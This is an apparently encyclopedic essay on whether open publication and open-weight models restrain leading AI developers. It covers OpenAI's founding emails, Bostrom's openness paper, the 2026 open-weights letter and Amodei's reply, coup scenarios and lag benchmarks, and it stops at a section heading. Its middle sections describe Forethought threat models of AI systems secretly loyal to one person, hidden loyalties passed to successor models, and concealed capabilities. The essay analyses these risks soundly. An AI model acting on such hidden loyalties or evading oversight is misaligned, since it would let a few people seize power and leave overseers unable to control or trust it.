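# Spreading AI research as a check on the power of leading AI developers

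## The argument that spreading AI research limits the power of its leaders

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers and executives fear that one of these companies, or a state behind it, could gain sole control of advanced AI and use it to dominate everyone else. One proposed safeguard is to publish research and release models so that rival firms, smaller developers and universities can work with systems nearly as good as the best. Supporters argue that no single developer could then monopolize the technology. Critics reply that this would also give powerful systems to people who are less careful with them.

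The argument shaped the founding of OpenAI in 2015. It came up again in a policy dispute in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other firms urged the US government not to restrict models that anyone can download.

### Leaders, followers and what passes between them

A leader is a developer, or the state behind it, whose AI systems are among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples in 2026. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* describes them as renting out access to their best models without releasing the models themselves. A follower reaches a given level of capability later than the leaders, and that delay is called the lag.

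Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Developers usually withhold the training data and the full training recipe, which is why The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent open-weight developers.

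One company can fill several of these roles. In *Edition 15*, Patience (2026) reported in October that Meta had released a closed model, Muse Wonder, which he placed at the frontier alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later Meta gave away the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open.

Universities receive more from the spread of AI research than they contribute. Training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, far beyond an academic budget, but a university can study and adapt a model that someone else trained. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own at Cornell. Universities do contribute, though, because academics publish their findings.

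Diffusion is the spread of AI methods, model weights or working capability from those who had them first to others. It can happen through published methods, code, weights or access to a running model, and different forms help different people.

A published method, such as a more efficient way to train, helps those who can already train models. They still need chips, data and engineers, and may struggle even with these. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that a neural network's results are often hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because they depend on finely tuned settings and on the hardware. Publishing the code removes much of that work, but developers still have to pay for training.

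Releasing a model's weights also spares recipients the cost of training, because the weights are the product of the training run. Recipients need only enough hardware to run the model, which can be surprisingly modest. According to Patience, Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios, which are Apple desktop computers. A hospital, a start-up or a criminal group can therefore use a model it could never have trained.

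A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. It can then monitor what they do, change what the model will answer and cut them off, none of which it can do to a copy on somebody else's machine. Users can still reproduce some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation costs less than developing the same capability from scratch.

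The difference between methods and weights matters for the argument. A rival who knows the methods and owns the chips can build the next model, while a user of downloaded weights can adapt the current model but depends on someone else for its successor. If the releases stopped, that user would keep a working system but fall further behind each year.

Somebody also has to pay for the releases. Artzi notes that volunteers can sustain open-source software with their labour, whereas training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. If the accusations of distillation against some open-weight developers are true, he adds, those developers are relying largely on the closed companies' spending. Developers that depend on the leaders' spending, or on government subsidies, are a less secure check on the leaders than developers that can fund themselves.

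### OpenAI's founding rationale

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence made public through a lawsuit and by OpenAI itself.

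Seven months later the two men became co-chairs of a new non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. It also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. OpenAI's page now reads "as possible", without "safely", but the founders evidently saw from the start that safety might limit how much they could share.

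In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no individual or small group could have an AI superpower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later quoted this remark in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a statement of OpenAI's purpose.

Levy asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used the technology too. Altman replied that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, just as in human society most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else was more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the exchange at greater length.

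Altman's answer relies on wide distribution to counter two threats, monopolists and criminals. Distribution protects against criminals only if many ordinary AIs can stop a few hostile ones.

Alexander rejected the trade. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who pauses to test a design before running it, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can run it at once, so openness would let the least careful person in the world set the pace. Alexander accepted that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it helps by stopping anyone from exploiting sole possession, but he doubted that these conditions hold. Another early critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, made the more practical objection that OpenAI, by sharing its results, would help create more competitors to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and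 that some of them might care less about safety.

OpenAI's founders privately had a similar worry. OpenAI (2024) released an email in which Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published this exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to choose emails that helped its case, but it is hard to read his reply as anything except agreement.

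In the fuller text that Willison (2024) posted, Sutskever argued that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He still favoured sharing everything in the short and possibly medium term, to help recruitment.

OpenAI's need for money had a similar effect. OpenAI says its leaders realized in early 2017 that their goal would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a non-profit, and began planning a for-profit company. OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best systems on its own servers.

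### Bostrom's 2017 paper

When Bostrom wrote his paper, he knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Bostrom started from the view that openness comes in several kinds and in degrees. A developer can be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and can share some of these while withholding others.

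He then asked how each kind would affect efforts to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend and to ensure that whoever holds such AI uses it for the common good. He welcomed openness about safety techniques and goals. He found openness about science and code harder to judge, because it would make a monopoly less likely but would also make the race between developers closer. He called his conclusions tentative.

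Bostrom observed that a project might publish freely in the early years, when it loses little by doing so, and stop when the technology becomes dangerous. He saw the appeal of this but noted that it undercuts a main reason for being open, because nobody can rely on openness as a promise to share the benefits if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment. OpenAI's history fits this pattern closely, and Sutskever's email describes exactly such a plan. Anyone who wants diffusion to restrain the leaders therefore has to ask whether it will continue once the leaders have the most to gain from stopping it.

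### The open letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched the open-weight model Kimi K3, which it claimed rivalled the leading systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration was already considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration, warning that restricting access to foreign models could create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express.

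Two days later, much larger firms issued a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*, and Google joined the same weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and a later copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270, not including Anthropic. More than ten years after his interview with Levy, Musk gave the letter his "full support", according to NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?*.

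The signatories argue mainly on economic grounds. They say open weights let organizations build on advanced models without training their own, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers. This competition, they argue, keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also say open weights improve security, because a few closed models amount to single points of failure and outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they could not see in a closed one. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and they ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

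The letter never claims that open-weight models match the best closed ones. It advises organizations to reserve frontier-scale systems for the hardest problems and to use cheaper models for everything else. Its argument is therefore stronger on prices and choice of supplier than on stopping a company or state that tries to seize power.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such models were "a public good" when they lacked dangerous capabilities. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Both sides also want targeted rules against illegitimate distillation. The signatories stress that distillation is a normal technique, while Amodei stresses that companies carry it out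 on an industrial scale.

He disagreed with them about safety. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily favours defenders over attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

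Amodei also fears concentration of power, but his main concern is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. The signatories see close followers as a safeguard against a few dominant suppliers, whereas Amodei sees China, one of those followers, as the most likely tyrant.

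Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported accusations, including one from White House adviser David Sacks, that Anthropic was using safety to defend its business. *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* (Revell, 2026) reported that Alex Karp of Palantir had also criticized the company. The criticism continued in November, when Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's AI chief, accused Amodei in a post of exaggerating the dangers so that open models would become illegal and he would stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quoted the post.

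Anthropic stands to lose from open weights because free models limit what it can charge. Patience observes that they can do this without winning much of the market. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal.

The signatories' interests are just as plain. Every downloaded model needs hardware to run on, and Nvidia sells most of it. Artzi suspects that Nvidia would also benefit from a market of many small developers, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving away a product that its rivals sell. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Artzi includes academics like himself in the list, and discloses that Google DeepMind also employs him. Because interests are spread this evenly, the number of signatures is very weak evidence of whether the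 argument is right.

### Five premises

People from Musk and Altman to the signatories of 2026 have argued that spreading AI research limits the power of its leaders. Their argument depends on five premises, which the following sections test in turn.

1. **Without diffusion, control of advanced AI would concentrate, and that would be bad.** Concentration here means that a few people or bodies control advanced AI and others cannot effectively resist or replace them. Alexander doubted that this was likely or very terrible, since governments tend to move against companies that grow too powerful.

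2. **Diffusion brings followers close to the leaders.** Amodei grants this for distillation, and regrets it. Whether published methods and released weights do the same is a separate matter, as is how long the effect lasts when the leaders have far more computing power.

3. **Close followers limit the leaders' power.** Altman meant that many AIs could counteract a dominant one. The signatories mostly mean that competition lowers prices and prevents lock-in. A customer who can change supplier has some power over a company, but may have none over an army.

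4. **The added risk from less cautious actors is smaller than the gain.** Caution is how far a developer tests, secures, delays or withholds a system because of the harm it could do. Dr. Amoral is the objection to this premise in its simplest form, and criminals who download a finished model are another.

5. **No safer means does the same work.** Regulators might restrain the leaders directly, for example, without giving anyone else the technology.

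The argument needs all of these premises. If followers stay far behind, or catch up without restraining anybody, diffusion adds risk without adding protection. If some safer measure would restrain the leaders equally well, there is little reason to accept the risk even when diffusion works. The conclusion may also depend on what spreads. A criminal without a data centre can do little with a paper on training methods, but can use released weights as easily as a university can.

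## What a monopoly over advanced AI would mean and how it could come about

People who warn about concentrated control of AI worry that a company could overcharge customers who have nowhere else to go, that a president could use AI to cancel elections, or that one country could dictate terms to every other country. These dangers differ in how likely they are, how much harm they would do and whether anyone could reverse them.

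### Market power, political takeover and dominance over other states

AI and cloud companies already have some market power. According to a 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, most buyers of AI services pay one of several providers, and indirectly pay an even smaller group of cloud companies. The essay warned that schools, charities and small businesses might eventually have only one company to buy from. A school district that had built its lessons and records around that company's AI would have to accept a price rise, or the loss of support for a minority language, because it would have no other supplier.

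*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, concludes that such power is worst when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get a review. A rival product would therefore protect the school district only if the district could switch to it in practice. Regulators and legislatures could still act against the company.

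In a political takeover, one person or a small group would gain control of a state and disable the institutions that could remove them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In one of their fictional scenarios, the US government puts all its most advanced AI development into a single project in 2030, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them design every later system to secretly obey him, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

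No one has gained a monopoly over advanced AI. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an early warning. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

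The dispute worries people on both sides. The government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on surveillance, and a court let part of the punishment stand. But Anthropic had power over the government too. In Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority judges say the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter its Claude models so they would not perform national-security functions. Neither side seized power, and each had to argue its case before judges, so this is weak evidence that a takeover is near.

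One state's dominance over others could begin with their dependence on its AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares this to borrowing another country's aircraft carriers or flying from its airfields, where the owner can cut off access. A country whose air defences ran on a model hosted abroad could lose them during a crisis. Dependence would become lasting dominance if the leading state also used AI to build weapons that no other state could match. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might make this possible, and that whoever staged a coup in the leading country might then control the rest of the world.

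Stead and Hobbs have a stricter test for extreme concentration of power, which *PowerBench* (2026) summarizes as acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment: a few people gain power, others lose theirs, and the arrangement becomes hard to undo. A dominant AI company that courts and customers can still resist meets only part of this test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes a sceptical view, similarly argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail.

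### How the number of leading developers could shrink

The rising cost of training is the simplest reason to expect fewer leading AI developers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and serving each extra user adds comparatively little. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each of them, while a developer with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger developer can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. Economists call a market with this tendency a natural monopoly.

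In 2025 Forethought cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Spending on data centres is far greater. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which cannot be cancelled, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Established companies can also obstruct newcomers directly through exclusive supply deals, bundling, control of technical standards and intellectual-property lawsuits, all mentioned in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts.

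So far, the rising cost of training has not produced a monopoly. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. By October 2026, at least one analyst also placed Meta at the frontier. Models age quickly, so the leader has to pay to train each new generation, and any company rich enough to do the same gets another chance to enter. On its own, rising cost seems likely to leave a few very large companies, which is bad for customers but still divides power among them.

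A more drastic change could come from AI that does AI research. A developer whose models can design better models makes progress faster, and the better models then speed up the next round. If the leader's research became ten times faster, a follower that stayed six months behind would trail by as much progress as previously took five years.

The gap need not last, because the follower can automate its own research when it reaches the same stage and will catch up if the leader's progress later slows. To make a temporary lead permanent, the leader has to use it. Forethought suggests that it might buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. This is the most plausible way for one company to escape ordinary competition, but it depends on an acceleration far stronger than any yet seen.

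Governments could also combine several developers into a single project. Forethought notes that a commission of the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A government might start such a project to keep AI away from terrorists and rival states, or to pool the country's chips. Forethought thinks the project could gain a lead of many years, much longer than a company could expect from publishing a model late.

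Some people want government control because they fear the companies. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that a weapon of mass destruction should not be left in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalization would take AI away from them, but it would also put a single government in charge of all the leading systems, which is how the story of Dr Reeves begins. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes central control altogether. It observes that every major technological revolution eventually prompts calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety and security.

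The US government had not taken this path by late 2026. It relied on a voluntary, non-binding commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September. A war or a devastating cyberattack could change its policy, and Forethought expects AI projects to receive less scrutiny in a crisis.

### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check in three ways.

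Leaders could replace people with AI systems trained to obey them personally. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. As commander-in-chief, the head of state insists that the robots follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law, but in their rush they never settle which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

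Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. A developer could train a system to appear to serve its owner while advancing somebody else's interests. The head of an AI company is in the best position to arrange this, and could order the AI systems that do the company's research to build the hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would build it into its successor, and the army might eventually buy a system that contained it. At present this would take a lot of skilled work by people who might reveal it, and the deceptive models that researchers have trained so far are easy to detect. Once AI does the engineering, few people may be in a position to notice.

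Exclusive access means that only a few people can use capabilities that others cannot soon obtain. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if such systems use computation as efficiently as the human brain. Someone with sole access to them could use them to hack the army's autonomous weapons, design new weapons in secret, or find legal loopholes and plan election campaigns. This person would not need to defeat the whole army to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other units from intervening.

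Exclusive access can develop inside a company as well as between companies. Employees currently use powerful models with few restrictions because they need them for their work. If AI takes over that work, senior executives may be the only people who still have access, and they could conceal how capable the models are.

Diffusion could reduce exclusive access much more directly than it could change whom a system obeys. Exclusive access depends on the gap between what one group has and what everyone else has. Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would struggle to take over a country, since others could keep it in check. But if an army's robots obey one general, they will go on obeying him even after a rival laboratory builds an equally good model. Diffusion would help auditors find such loyalties when they are secret, because auditors need AI about as good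 as the developer's. They would still have to persuade the developer to let them examine the model and its training data.

Forethought says a few actors can keep exclusive access even when many people have the same model, if only those few have the chips to run it at full strength. A university that can run ten copies cannot compete with a company that can run ten million. Leading developers also use their new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought wants most capabilities made widely available but would share the most dangerous ones only with trusted overseers.

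### Weak steps in the argument

Forethought's argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots that replace soldiers and factory workers. Forethought says that current systems are far from this, and that researchers disagree about when or whether it will arrive. Until it does, anyone who wants to seize power still needs the help of many people.

Even with such AI, some routes to power remain difficult. A secret army needs factories, metal and electricity, which are hard to hide. Forethought argues that a company could instead build an ordinary robot industry in full view and convert it to making weapons when the government tried to break it up. This is possible, but the government would first have to let one company acquire enormous industrial power. A company could take over an army by hacking only if the army had fielded many autonomous weapons with flaws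 that an attacker could exploit all at once. A company might also try to win power through better strategy and persuasion, but Forethought concedes that it is unclear how far AI will outdo people at either.

Sole possession may also be hard to maintain. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If it is, the leading developers already lack exclusive access to their own models. But this theft would give the capability to only one more government, and it would do little to help Americans facing a coup at home.

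States that fall behind may try to stop the leader. *AI Sovereignty* reports that data centres have already become strategic targets. Attacks on them could stop one country from gaining lasting dominance, but would start a war.

Voters and legislators might intervene as well. According to Wiblin, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in the 2026 elections, and AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing. But Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a presidential veto, which Wiblin thinks will be hard to find for an AI bill. Because elections and legislation are slow, they are much better at checking a company that gains market power over a decade than a laboratory that pulls ahead in six months.

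Power could also concentrate without any coup. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar judges it fairly likely that AI will replace human workers and that feedback loops will give some developers a large lead. An 80,000 Hours interview with her includes a scenario in which elections continue in a country that AI has made rich. Voters choose whoever offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public hears.

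A government that can tax AI companies has less need of its citizens' work and goodwill. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse" in countries that depend on oil or minerals, whose governments often become less accountable. Spreading AI models does little about this danger, because it does not make human labour valuable again, and cheap AI in every workplace could make it less valuable sooner.

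### Bostrom's case for fewer powers

Bostrom questions the assumption, made by many supporters of diffusion, that a world with several powers is safer than a world with one. He distinguishes two outcomes. In one, a small group captures the future, so that its narrow interests decide what happens. In the other, the world becomes a singleton, his term for a world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level.

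A singleton could be a tyrant's empire or a democratic world federation in which billions of people have a say. Capture by small groups could happen without a singleton if several countries each fell to their own dictator. Bostrom thinks openness about AI makes both a singleton and capture less likely. Someone who fears tyranny may therefore welcome openness because it reduces the risk of capture, but still regret that it makes a world federation harder to achieve.

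He gives the example of a technology that favours attack. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while defence remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors can make it, someone will eventually release it, whether by accident, as blackmail, in a war or out of a wish to end the world. If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of releasing the organism each year, the chance that nobody does so in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance of fifty years without a release is about 78 per cent with five actors and less than 1 per cent with a hundred.

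Actors can lower these risks by agreeing on controls, and Bostrom thinks agreement may be easier when fewer of them have advanced AI. He also worries about economic competition. If computer programs can have feelings, companies would have an incentive to copy digital workers until the last one barely earned its running costs, however miserable that made them. If a country passed laws to protect them, the work might move elsewhere. Forethought fears a single project but concedes that centralization could reduce racing between developers, lead to more safety work and make model weights harder to steal.

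Openness can even help a small group to win. If laboratories keep their discoveries secret, each has to make all the necessary ones alone, which gives a large laboratory a huge advantage. If everyone publishes, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea. Bostrom suggests that a group's chances would then rise only in proportion to its size. A group of ten would have a tenth of the chance of a group of a hundred, whereas under secrecy it might have had almost none. This matters only if enough computing power is available and one missing idea is holding everyone back. If computing power is the bottleneck, those who own the most chips keep the advantage even when ideas are shared.

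The arithmetic about the microorganism also suggests a reply to Bostrom, which is that the danger of attack is a good reason to prefer a few powers to many, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to a few. Cutting the number of actors from a hundred to five raises the chance of fifty safe years from under 1 per cent to 78 per cent. Going from five to one raises that chance only to 95 per cent, and this assumes the sole owner is no more reckless than the others were. A ruler with no rivals might be more careful because it isn't racing anyone, but it might also be less careful because it has nobody to fear.

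Bostrom also argues for coordination, but a company or government that won the AI race might not provide it on terms others would accept. Forethought fears that an entrenched ruler could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, in which case the people living under that ruler may never get the second chance that several powers would have after failing to coordinate. That second chance is the strongest reason to want more than one leader, although it depends on the powers surviving long enough to reach an agreement.

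Surviving that long takes more than having several owners of AI. According to Belshaw's summary in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers argues that decentralization works only within a framework that can coordinate the parties, set limits and step in when something goes wrong. Spreading AI research does not create that framework, and it increases the number of parties who would have to agree to one.

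## How far behind the leaders other developers are, and what helps them catch up

The argument for diffusion depends on other developers staying close behind the leaders, and since 2023 they mostly have. The best open-weight models can usually do what the best closed models did three to ten months earlier, depending on the test. It is much harder to say how much the leaders' own openness has helped the followers keep up.

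### Epoch AI's estimate: three to four months

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, explains the statistics behind the index. Each benchmark has a difficulty *b*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability *c* should score 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *b*))). Epoch finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best predict all the known scores at once, so it can rate a model that has not been tested on every benchmark.

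To turn scores into a time lag, Epoch identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better than that one. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

Epoch's average lag of about four months measures how long open models take to stop being clearly worse than closed ones, which is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

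Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, five months earlier. By the strict standard, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, though the two scores' margins of error overlap.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The newer estimate is one month longer, but that increase is smaller than the difference between the estimates under the generous and strict standards, so it is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

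### Tests that find a longer lag

Epoch warns that its figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The questions in a public benchmark are available to anyone, so a developer can train a model on similar ones. Ihle and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How far behind are open models*. For 17 benchmarks, they calculated the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them about 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

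They found a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. They also found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. Some of the private results may exaggerate the gap. Private testers often use outside companies to host the open models so that the developers never see the questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure with different tests, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models on nine benchmarks, including two that it describes as uncontaminated.

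The gap is also wider on long tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

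AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it ran only a few kinds and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. It estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the unusually large gains that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

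That caution now looks sensible. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 could not complete the hardest stages of turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI noted that its estimate of K3's hacking ability rested on one benchmark and was less certain than its other scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organizations used different tests, so these results don't prove that the gap has widened since July.

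Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, estimated a shorter lag in September. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its report, uses data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a person. Mozilla estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In its data, the task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so at any moment they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

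Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and its other comparisons show that the gap varies by task. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of how well models build web pages, but on finding several facts in a very long text, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent.

The gap varies so much between skills that its measured size depends largely on the choice of test. Supporters and opponents of open weights can therefore each find a figure that suits them. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. The blogger scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the use of software tools, and none tested hacking, long texts or serious mathematics. On one popular index weighted towards everyday coding and office tasks, scaling01 found K3 less than two months behind. On a preliminary version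 of Epoch's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and on very hard mathematics it trailed a model that was seven months old.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Analysts also disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap opens and closes in cycles. A leader jumps ahead with a new approach, then others work out how it did so and catch up. They estimate that open models took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable model for long tasks with software tools. They conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era.

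There have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model opens each one. When they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the starting point of the latest era, catching up took six months. They also tested mostly with public benchmarks. They say they still prefer a closed model for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on their tests. Ihle and colleagues included private benchmarks and found the opposite trend. The safest reading is that the lag has stayed within a range of several months since 2024, with no clear direction.

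All these measurements start from the day a leader releases a model to the public, when its own staff may have been using it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, its public model of that generation. With a 114-day delay, a follower that matches a four-month-old public model and releases its own immediately could be nearly eight months behind the leader's own researchers. This hidden lead matters most to people who fear that a company could secretly use its best system.

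Past lags can also be a misleading guide to how long a follower will need to match today's best model. scaling01 estimated that if past trends continued, Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch, roughly twice K3's lag on the same index. The forecast extends fitted trend lines, and a single strong release could make it wrong.

### How followers do more with less

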